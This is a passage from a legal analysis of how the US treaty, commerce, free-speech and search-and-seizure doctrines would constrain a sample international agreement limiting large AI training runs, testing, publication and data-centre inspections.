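Henkin and Golove still have the stronger practical argument. Many treaties are not self-executing, so on Scalia's view the United States could make a valid promise that Congress had no power to keep. Rosenkranz answers that the president can negotiate treaties that courts apply directly, but most lawyers think a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself. Sloss (2015) criticised the majority in *Bond v. United States* for misunderstanding the design of the chemical weapons treaty, but considered Scalia's constitutional error far more damaging. A reply on Just Security noted that nobody had taken the Scalia argument seriously in the first 215 years of the Constitution. That neglect is some evidence against his reading, though lawyers had little reason to examine the question while Congress rarely tried to regulate local matters.

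Lawyers had expected *Bond* to cut *Holland* back. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* (Dodge, 2014) notes that only three justices would have enforced limits on the treaty power, and only two accepted the Rosenkranz reading. *Holland* therefore still binds lower courts. Several of the justices who decided *Bond* have since left the Court, however, so a government that drafted an AI statute to depend entirely on *Holland* would be taking a risk that is probably unnecessary.

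### What Congress can do without a treaty

The gap in federal power that *Holland* filled has mostly closed. Since the late 1930s the Supreme Court has read the commerce power much more broadly than the district courts did in the bird cases. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) it remarked that the old assumption that the commerce power did not reach migratory wildlife was clearly flawed. Congress could therefore protect the birds today without a treaty.

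Congress has a clearer basis for regulating a company that trains and sells AI models than it had for protecting the migratory birds in *Missouri v. Holland*. The company buys chips made in Taiwan, takes investment from several states and sells access to its models around the world. Congress can regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states, including how businesses make the products they sell across state lines, as it has done for cars, drugs and food for decades.

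The commerce power also covers some activity that is neither commercial nor interstate. *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) concerned two Californians who used marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed. One of them, Diane Monson, grew her own, and federal agents destroyed all six of her plants. She had sold nothing, and the plants had never left the state. The Court still held, six to three, that Congress could ban them. It reasoned that Congress had a rational basis for believing that home-grown marijuana, taken as a whole, substantially affects the interstate market, because some of the drug would leak into that market and officers could not easily tell where any given batch came from. The Court relied on *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), which had upheld a penalty on a farmer for growing too much wheat, even though he used part of it on his own farm.

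Two limits on the commerce power matter here. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity and its link to commerce was too remote. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that the commerce power did not support the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most Americans buy health insurance. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the power "presupposes the existence of commercial activity to be regulated," and that going without insurance was not such activity. The requirement survived because a different majority treated the penalty for not buying insurance as a tax.

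*NFIB* is little help to a developer who objects to clause 1, since a training run is something the developer does. The case would matter if Congress ordered people to enter the field. For example, a statute that made every household buy software to detect AI training would look much like the insurance requirement. A rule that a company must test its models before releasing them is different, because the company can avoid testing by not releasing them.

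| Clause of the sample agreement | Could Congress enact it without a treaty? | Where doubt remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No run above 10^26 operations | Yes, under the commerce power | Runs that nobody will ever sell or release |
| 2. Test each model and publish the results | Yes, for models that a developer releases | Free speech, as to the duty to publish |
| 3. Inspectors may enter data centres | Yes, as a way to enforce clauses 1 and 2 | Limits on searches |
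| 4. No publication on listed subjects | Mostly, since publication usually crosses state lines | Free speech, which is a serious obstacle |
| 5. An international body changes the limit, and foreign inspectors approve runs | Congress can set limits and require approval by an American agency | Whether it can hand those decisions to people outside the government |

Most of the doubts in the table concern restraints or the separation of powers, and a treaty would not remove them. If anything, the commerce power makes *Reid* more important for AI, because a company that cannot argue that Congress lacks power will look for a restraint to invoke instead.

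Congress could also tax large training runs, as *NFIB* suggests, or attach conditions to federal research grants. Another option is to limit its ban to chips that have moved in interstate or foreign commerce. Courts have generally accepted similar wording in the federal law against gun possession by people with felony convictions.

### A hobbyist, a university and a whiteboard

A high-end gaming card performs about 8 × 10^13 operations a second, or 3.2 × 10^13 at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. A hobbyist training models at home on one such card would need about 99,000 years to reach the limit in clause 1, and almost ten years to reach the 10^22 operations at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. The constitutional question hardly arises for clause 1, since the hobbyist cannot break it alone.

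Clause 2 has no threshold, so it would apply if the hobbyist adapted an existing model and gave it away online. Under *Raich*, Congress could probably regulate that, because free models compete with paid ones, anyone can copy them, and the release crosses state lines. A model that never leaves the hobbyist's computer is more like Monson's plants, and Congress would have to show why a general rule would fail without covering it. Clause 2 doesn't cover such a model because it applies only to models that will be released.

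Suppose that a group of universities trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a government-funded supercomputer, purely to study how such models learn, and promises never to sell it. The universities would say that research is no more economic than carrying a gun. The government could reply, with good reason, that a ban exempting every non-commercial run would be easy to evade, and that a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are easy to copy once they exist. Research laboratories also change their plans, as OpenAI did when it created a for-profit arm in 2019 after starting as a non-profit in 2015. Scalia's separate opinion in *Raich* would also help the government, since he thought Congress could regulate non-economic local activity where a broader regulation of commerce would otherwise fail. A court would probably uphold the ban. A state university would have no better argument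 than a private one, as long as the same rule applied to both.

This reasoning depends on Congress being consistent. Thomas, who dissented in *Raich*, wrote in 2021 that the decision might no longer hold, because the federal government had come to tolerate marijuana in many states while still banning it. If Congress exempted many non-commercial AI projects, a university without an exemption could make a similar complaint.

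The commerce power is hardest to apply to research done without a computer. MIRI's draft would restrict research on making training more efficient, which a mathematician might do on a whiteboard and discuss only with a few colleagues in the same building. Nothing has moved between states and nobody has sold anything. The government could argue that a better algorithm would transform a national market, but that resembles the chain of inferences the Court refused to accept in *Lopez*. A treaty could make a difference here, because under *Holland* the government would not need the commerce power. But the First Amendment protects the discussion, and the treaty could not remove that restraint.

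### State right-to-compute laws

Some states have begun to protect the activity that an AI agreement would limit. Montana was the first, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, with a law its governor signed on April 16, 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government actions that restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources "for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest." This test is similar to strict scrutiny, which American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights and which governments usually find hard to pass.

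A developer in Montana could not use the act to resist a federal statute that carried out clause 1. The act defines a government entity as a unit of state or local government, disclaims any effect on federal law, and protects only lawful uses, which would exclude a run that Congress had banned. Even a state law that tried to override the federal statute would fail under the Supremacy Clause. California's permission for medical marijuana did not protect Monson's plants from federal law, and Missouri's statute claiming ownership of wild birds did not defeat the bird treaty.

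The act does affect cities and counties. In Yellowstone County, a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre, and more than 7,000 residents' signatures were gathered for a petition to require a two-thirds vote of the county before any such development. County officials did not know whether the new law let them regulate the project (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). In November 2026 a small company, CubCloud AI, sued the city of Missoula over a zoning change that blocks data centres in the city, arguing that the ban is not narrowly tailored (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*).

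Other states have moved more slowly. New Hampshire's legislature considered a similar bill in 2026, but it did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). A proposal to put the right into the state's constitution had already failed in January. Montana's act is an ordinary statute, so cities and state agencies must obey it, but a later legislature can repeal it or override it with a stricter AI law. A constitutional right would bind the legislature too.

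These laws would have the most effect if Washington signed an AI agreement but Congress passed no statute. Suppose the United States joined a non-binding arrangement to limit large runs, and a Montana agency tried to honour it by issuing a rule. With no federal law to override the act, the agency would have to show that the limit was necessary. The act lists interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud and the nuisances that data centres cause. It does not mention catastrophic risks from AI or promises to foreign governments, but the list is not exhaustive, so a court could accept either.

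Congress also generally cannot order state officials to administer a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. It is unsettled whether a treaty could justify such an order. Holmes's view of the Tenth Amendment suggests it could, but *Printz* relied on the structure of the whole Constitution as well as on that amendment. Congress could avoid the question by using a federal agency with its own inspectors.

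## Free speech and limits on training, testing and publication

The First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, is the restraint most likely to obstruct an AI agreement. Clause 4 of the sample agreement silences researchers, clause 2 requires companies to publish, and some lawyers think even a limit on training restricts expression. Under *Reid*, the government cannot answer these objections just by citing the agreement. The Supreme Court applied that rule to free speech in a dispute about protest signs.

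### Signs outside the Soviet embassy

In 1938 Congress banned signs within 500 feet of a foreign embassy in Washington if they tended to bring the foreign government into "public odium" or "public disrepute." Decades later, Michael Boos and Bridget Brooker challenged the law because they wanted to hold signs reading "RELEASE SAKHAROV" and "SOLIDARITY" outside the Soviet embassy. The law's defenders relied on the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which gives host countries a "special duty" to prevent any impairment of an embassy's dignity.

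In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the US Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs by five votes to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that the United States has a vital interest in complying with international law. But she quoted Black's sentence from *Reid* and concluded that an interest does not automatically become "compelling" under the First Amendment just because international law recognises it. Five justices joined this part of her opinion, Part II-B. Only three joined Part II-A, which explained why the ban was content-based, meaning it depended on what a sign said. Justices Brennan and Marshall agreed that it was, but for broader reasons.

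Besides relying on *Reid*, O'Connor assumed that protecting diplomats' dignity might be a compelling interest and asked whether the ban was narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricted no more speech than necessary. Congress had carried out the same treaty duty in the rest of the country with a milder law, which punished people who intimidated, harassed or obstructed foreign officials. In 1976 it had repealed that law's ban on picketing because of concerns about free speech. New York reportedly had more foreign missions than Washington, and the milder law was enough there.

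In *Boos*, the Court left open whether international law could ever require judges to adjust their First Amendment analysis. It also upheld another part of the 1938 law, which let police break up gatherings near embassies, after the lower court had limited it to gatherings that threatened an embassy's security or peace. A government defending an AI agreement could therefore use the agreement as evidence that a danger is serious and widely recognised. It would struggle, though, if Congress had found a less restrictive way to meet the same obligation. A challenger might also point to less restrictive laws in other member countries, although *Boos* relied only on American ones.

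### How the United States limits its promises

American treaty practice follows the same rule. The Genocide Convention obliges its members to punish public incitement to genocide, which could cover some speech that the First Amendment protects. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee proposed a reservation, a condition that limits what a country accepts when it joins a treaty (Congressional Research Service, 1985). When the United States ratified the convention in November 1988, it declared that nothing in the treaty required or authorised any action that the Constitution prohibits "as interpreted by the United States."

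Several allies objected to the U.S. reservation. Britain, Italy and the Netherlands complained that it left unclear what the United States had promised. Finland, Norway and Denmark invoked the general principle that a country may not use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces their statements in *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide*.

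The United States was more specific in 1992, when it joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 20 of the covenant requires countries to prohibit war propaganda and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. Under the American reservation, the article does not authorise or require any restriction on speech that the Constitution and laws of the United States protect. Eleven European countries objected to other American conditions, such as the one allowing the execution of juvenile offenders, according to *United States of America CCPR Reservations and Declarations*. None of them objected to the reservation to Article 20. One likely reason is that it specified exactly which promise the United States was not making.

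The United States could also attach a reservation to clause 4. Without one, *Reid* would still stop the government from enforcing an unconstitutional ban on publication, but the country would be breaking its promise to the other members. A reservation would avoid that breach by allowing American laboratories to publish what foreign ones could not. Other governments might refuse it, because a ban on publication achieves little if one country's researchers are exempt. They could also prohibit reservations altogether, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its articles.

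### Is a training run speech?

Training means running a program that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights until the model performs well on its training data. A court would probably treat this as conduct rather than speech, because nobody is addressing an audience. Some conduct does carry a message, and the Supreme Court set the test for regulating it in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Court upheld his conviction because the law's purpose, keeping the draft running smoothly, was unrelated to his message.

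Under *O'Brien*, a rule that incidentally limits expression is valid if it meets four conditions:

- The government has constitutional power over the subject.
- The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
- That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
- The rule limits expression no more than is essential to the interest.

Clause 1 meets the first condition through the commerce power and should also meet the second. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper published by MIRI on how American courts might treat AI licensing and secret research, notes that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests. Preventing an AI catastrophe is a weightier aim than either. Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the paper's analysis as a starting point. MIRI wants strict limits on AI, so the paper's warnings about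 what courts would reject deserve particular attention.

The third condition depends on why the government wants the limit. A cap meant to stop chatbots from spreading persuasive propaganda concerns people's opinions, while one meant to prevent AI systems from escaping human control or helping to build weapons does not. In *Boos*, O'Connor treated the ban on signs as aimed at speech because the government justified it by the signs' effect on the diplomats who read them. Negotiators would strengthen developers' case against clause 1 if they listed propaganda among the dangers in the preamble to an AI agreement.

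Some writers think training deserves more protection. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set a model's aims and design its guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling, but a majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Choosing millions of documents to train a model could be similar.

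Even if Barthold is right, clause 1 leaves those choices to the developer. It restricts only the amount of computation, and it treats a chatbot and a weather model alike. A developer would have to argue that limiting the means of expression limits expression itself. *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) offers some support for that argument. In that case the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because only a few large papers had to pay it. Similarly, only a few companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations. But the comparison seems weak, because Minnesota's tax was aimed at publications, whereas clause 1 covers anyone who trains any kind of model.

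*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also favours the government. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but used intermediate scrutiny, because the government's concern was China's access to Americans' data rather than the content of the videos. They also gave weight to the government's judgment about national security. A limit on computation can probably pass the same test, since a law that could close a platform with 170 million American users did.

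Drafters can do the most about the fourth condition. Clause 1 would be easier to defend if the implementing statute explained why 10^26 operations marks a real change in danger and required regular reviews of the number. As training methods improve, new models below the threshold can be more capable than older ones above it, which makes the cap fit its purpose less well. An exemption for medical or scientific models should depend on the model's capabilities rather than the content of its output.

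### Code, weights and the words a chatbot produces

No clause bans releasing a model outright, but clause 2 delays release until the developer has run its tests, and the list in clause 4 could include weights. Whether those rules restrict speech depends partly on a dispute that began over encryption software.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules treated encryption as a weapon and required him to get a licence before publishing the program online. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that source code, which programmers write and read, was protected expression and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. Their opinion is not binding because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before that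 could happen.

Two later rulings remain in force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a magazine that posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher found that courts have often ruled for the government on such grounds since then. One court, for instance, refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

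Weights are harder to classify than source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in a 2024 article that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them, since people do not normally read weights or use them to explain ideas to one another. In a discussion for congressional staff, summarised in Brookings' *Constitutional Constraints on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the best reading of *Bernstein* is that code is sometimes speech. Mark and Scher agree with him about weights, which they compare to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. They say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but this overstates the ruling, because the panel expressed no opinion on object code.

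Jess Miers, a lawyer who took part in the same discussion, replied that people make decisions at every stage of building a model, so it is hard to say where human expression stops. A developer could add that unreadable data is often protected. For example, nobody can read a film file, yet the government could not ban films by banning the files. But a film file determines what the audience will see, whereas a model produces different words for every user, most of which its developer never anticipated. Rozenshtein's position therefore seems more persuasive for weights in general, but less so for a researcher who publishes a small model to demonstrate a finding to other researchers, because those weights are part of a scientific exchange.

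Developers can also argue that the words a model produces are protected, so a rule about the model is a rule about speech. A court first considered this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company whose chatbot he had been using. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*.

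FIRE, a free-speech organisation, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection for AI output the government would have almost limitless power over the information AI systems may provide. Lyons also concludes, in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), that many chatbot answers are protected. The best support for both positions is the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights.

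This right would probably protect people who use a chatbot from a law that banned its answers on a political subject. It gives a developer much less help against a limit on the size of training runs, since people could still ask models about anything they liked. Courts also do not treat everything an algorithm produces as expression. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds, describing personalised feeds for minors as a "mirror" of the users' own interests (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

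### Testing before release

The duty to test in clause 2 mostly regulates conduct, like the safety tests for cars and drugs. It would come closer to regulating speech if the agreement also set a pass mark. Testers judge a language model largely by its output, so a pass mark could in effect require a company to change that output. Mark and Scher think that refusing to approve a model because it gives instructions for biological weapons might count as a content-based restriction. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny, as in *Boos*. They expect that it could do so for such specific dangers, but they are less confident about the risk of losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

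Requiring advance approval raises an additional problem, because a licensing system for protected speech is a prior restraint, meaning that it stops expression before it happens. Courts accept such systems only if officials have clear standards and decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. These safeguards are unnecessary if the system regulates only the time, place or manner of speech without regard to its content.

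Clause 5, under which foreign inspectors approve large training runs, gives the inspectors no standards or deadline, and the developer could not easily sue them in an American court. These omissions would matter only if a court decided that training was protected as speech, but a drafter could easily remove the risk. The statute could list the grounds for refusal, treat silence after 30 days as approval, and let the developer challenge a refusal before a federal judge. The 30-day limit would have to be firm, unlike the one in the annotated treaty.

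### Making a company publish its results

The duty to publish is the more vulnerable half of clause 2, because the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak. The outcome of a challenge usually depends on which of three standards the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains them.

| Standard | When it applies to a required statement | What the government must show |
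| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law tells someone what to say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | When the statement is commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | When the statement is commercial, purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

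The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs. For years, courts applied this standard to most factual disclosures by businesses.

The Supreme Court made disclosure requirements harder to defend in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, which included abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* standard, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked another California law, which made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It applied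 strict scrutiny because the reports required companies to take positions on disputed political questions.

Scientific disagreement, like political disagreement, can make a required statement controversial. Courts have also rejected required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about the risks of advanced AI. If clause 2 required a company to state how likely its model was to cause a catastrophe, the company could argue that the government was forcing it to take a side in that dispute.

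The Ninth Circuit is already considering a challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it. He concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" as the case developed. The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Free-speech advocates are divided over such laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute's brief supporting California argues that governments need room to require accurate information about commercial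 products, according to the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to connect the disclosure to a product, and not to impose the government's framing of a disputed issue. If clause 2 followed this advice, it would require a company that sells access to a model to run tests from an official list and publish the scores with a description of the method. The company could add its own view of what the scores meant. A statement such as "The model answered 62% of the questions correctly" is factual, even if people disagree about how much the score matters.

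The duty to publish is harder to apply to hobbyists who give away adapted models. Judge Bernal's reasoning depended on customers comparing products, and these hobbyists have no customers. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, and the safest solution would be to exempt free models below some size.

Negotiators might instead have companies send the results to a government agency in confidence, as the published drafts do. This would keep dangerous details out of public view, but the First Amendment would still apply. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses assess the risks their services posed to children, even though they had to give the assessments only to the state's attorney general, and only on request. Here too, requiring a factual report would be legally safer than requiring a company's opinion of its own product.

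### Banning publication

Clause 4, which forbids anyone to publish research on listed subjects, is the least likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. A ban on a subject is a content-based restriction on speech. If the government enforces it with an injunction, a court order that stops publication in advance, it is also a classic prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said that the main purpose of the freedom of the press was to prevent such restraints. The Court allowed narrow exceptions, such as for the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

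In 1971 the government invoked a national security exception when it asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat his phrase as the Court's test, although it comes from a separate opinion that only one other justice joined. The documents were classified, but that did not prevent their publication. An agreed list of forbidden subjects would not prevent publication either, unless a court was willing to enforce it.

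In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin granted an injunction that stopped a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It." Its author, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and had worked from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons no matter who produces it. Such data is "born secret," meaning that no official has to classify it. The judge reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war and end everyone's rights.

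The injunction lasted about six months. A newspaper in Madison then printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. The notes to *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It also mention this gap, and that article's research ban would cover teaching as well as publishing. One trial court's decision is a weak precedent for clause 4, and the facts were unusually favourable to the government because everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do and the magazine article claimed to explain how one worked.

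The harm from publishing most AI research would be neither direct nor immediate. Suppose clause 4 covered methods that make training more efficient, and that such methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a lawful run of 10^26 operations would achieve what had taken 8 × 10^26 at the start. The government would have a serious reason to keep those methods secret, since they would steadily weaken clause 1. But before any single paper led to harm, someone would have to read it, obtain the chips, train a model and then lose control of it or misuse it. Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

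The government's best counterargument is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let Congress ban training in peaceful dispute resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that any particular lesson would lead to an attack. Mark and Scher think this decision would help the government defend limits on the release of dangerous models. The decision gives less support to clause 4, because the law in *Holder* covered help coordinated with the groups and left people free to publish their own views. Clause 4 would apply to independent researchers writing for the public.

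Congress could instead punish researchers after they published. This would avoid the special rule against prior restraints, but a criminal law aimed at a scientific subject would still have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Limiting the ban to companies would not help much. Mark and Scher suggest that commercial research might receive less protection than academic work, but commercial speech mainly means speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement, and a technical paper does not fall into that category just because a company's employees wrote it.

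A clause would have a realistic chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge only if it were limited to specific technical details that would directly enable a named harm, such as working instructions for disabling the safeguards on a dangerous model. The government would have to persuade a judge in each case, with evidence and on a short timetable. Even then, the agreement could not guarantee that the government would win, so the United States would also need a reservation like the one it made to Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

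Secrecy agreements raise fewer constitutional problems. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. An agency could put similar terms in its contracts with laboratories it hires for sensitive AI research, but those terms would not bind companies without government contracts.

Scientists can also keep quiet by choice. In 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld their finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists misjudged graphite after faulty measurements and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Such silence does not violate the First Amendment as long as officials do not coerce it.

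## Inspections, trade secrets and seized hardware

Clause 3 of the sample agreement lets international inspectors enter data centres, but the Fourth Amendment limits how they could do so in the United States. It forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it allows a judge to issue a warrant only on probable cause, which normally means good reason to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. Under *Reid*, the government cannot justify an unreasonable search by citing a promise to another country. Although the amendment restrains only the American government and the inspectors would work for an international body, a court would almost certainly treat the search as the government's own if federal officials compelled a company to open its doors.

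### When inspectors need a warrant

On September 11, 1975, a federal workplace-safety inspector visited Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company; its name had come up in the agency's selection process. The inspector had no warrant, so the company's president, Bill Barlow, refused to let him into the employees' area. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the safety statute was unconstitutional in allowing inspections without a warrant. Justice Byron White reasoned that the Fourth Amendment could hardly have been meant to exclude businesses, since colonial merchants had especially resented British searches of their premises.

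The administrative warrant that Barlow could insist on is easy to get. An agency needs no evidence that the business has broken a rule if it can show a judge that it chose the site under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how many people work in an industry and how often the agency wants to inspect it. The agency can apply without telling the owner, so its inspectors can still arrive unannounced.

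Los Angeles had a stricter rule for hotels, which had to show their guest registers to the police on demand. Officers could arrest on the spot any owner who refused. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they faced a penalty. Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested that officers could instead fill in a simple subpoena, which an owner could challenge before an administrative judge.

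If Congress copied clause 3 into a statute word for word and punished anyone who refused entry, the statute would probably fail under *Patel*. Adding a provision for warrants or subpoenas would fix the problem. The agreement itself could then help the government by supplying the neutral plan that a judge needs, if it selected data centres at random or by the number of chips they held.

### Are AI data centres closely regulated?

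The Court allows some inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, whose owners know from the start that officials will check on them. It has recognised only liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards as such industries. The junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), is the most useful to a government that wants to inspect data centres. Police officers entered a Brooklyn yard without a warrant, found that the owner had neither a licence nor the required records, and searched the yard for stolen vehicles. New York's rules for vehicle dismantlers were fairly recent, but the Court reasoned that cars were too, and that dismantling them was a new branch of the scrap and second-hand trade, which the state had long supervised.

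Even in these industries, the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the rules must be regular enough to substitute for a warrant. The Los Angeles ordinance failed the last requirement partly because it let the police inspect any hotel as often as they liked.

A government that had just signed an AI agreement would stress the danger of AI. The *Patel* majority wrote that hotels, unlike the four recognised industries, are not "intrinsically dangerous," and the agreement would presumably rest on the view that very large training runs are. But most data centres store files, process payments and host websites, and they have no history of close supervision. The agreement cannot create that history by itself. In *Patel*, Sotomayor thought the city was wise not to argue that its own inspection rule made hotels a closely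 regulated industry.

Justice Scalia, who dissented in *Patel*, thought the test should be what people entering a business expected, not how dangerous the business was. His approach would not help the government at first either, because today's developers built their clusters without expecting inspectors. It would help later if Congress licensed training runs above a compute threshold for several years, because a company that then entered the field would know what it was accepting. Scalia also listed businesses that lower courts had added to the Supreme Court's four closely regulated industries, including pharmacies, barbershops and rabbit dealers. After *Patel*, the trial judge in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* put California's massage businesses in the same category, and the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, agreed in 2021.

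Clusters licensed for very large runs could therefore eventually qualify for the exception, while ordinary data centres probably would not. But negotiators have little reason to depend on it, because without it inspectors would only need a warrant, which a judge would usually grant.

### Arms inspectors and the Constitution

Lawyers studied how foreign inspectors could enter American factories long before anyone proposed inspecting AI. In *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958), published a year after *Reid*, Louis Henkin concluded that the Constitution left room for extensive inspection of private industry if the procedures respected individual rights. He did not think a treaty could set those rights aside. In *The Treaty Makers and the Law Makers* (1959), he observed that both sides in the fight over the Bricker Amendment had agreed that treaties are subject to constitutional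 limits. He was optimistic about inspections partly because he wrote before 1967, when the Supreme Court first required warrants for routine inspections of homes and businesses.

In 1988, ten years after *Barlow's*, the law professor David Koplow warned that the Fourth Amendment could seriously restrict surprise searches of private property. The Reagan administration had proposed a chemical weapons treaty with inspections "anytime, anywhere," and Koplow wanted negotiators to deal with the problem while they were still drafting.

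The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for constitutional limits on inspections. The OPCW, the organisation in The Hague that carries out the convention, routinely inspects chemical plants, and any member country can request a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects. The host country must then give "the greatest degree of access taking into account any constitutional obligations" concerning property rights or searches. It may not use this provision to hide a violation, and if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means.

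This wording protects the United States abroad as well as companies at home. Since the convention bars reservations to its articles, the United States could not have joined on the condition that its own search rules came first. But the text already allows for constitutional limits, so an American judge who refuses a warrant does not automatically put the country in breach. Clause 3 has no such provision and would be much better with one.

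Critics were not satisfied, because the convention does not mention warrants and leaves each country to work out its own constitutional obligations. The former judge Robert Bork objected that a foreign state could demand an inspection "without the grounds that are essential for a search warrant." Opponents sent this passage to senators in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Citizens' Letter on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). Ronald Rotunda, a law professor, complained that inspectors could look for evidence of crimes without going before a judge.

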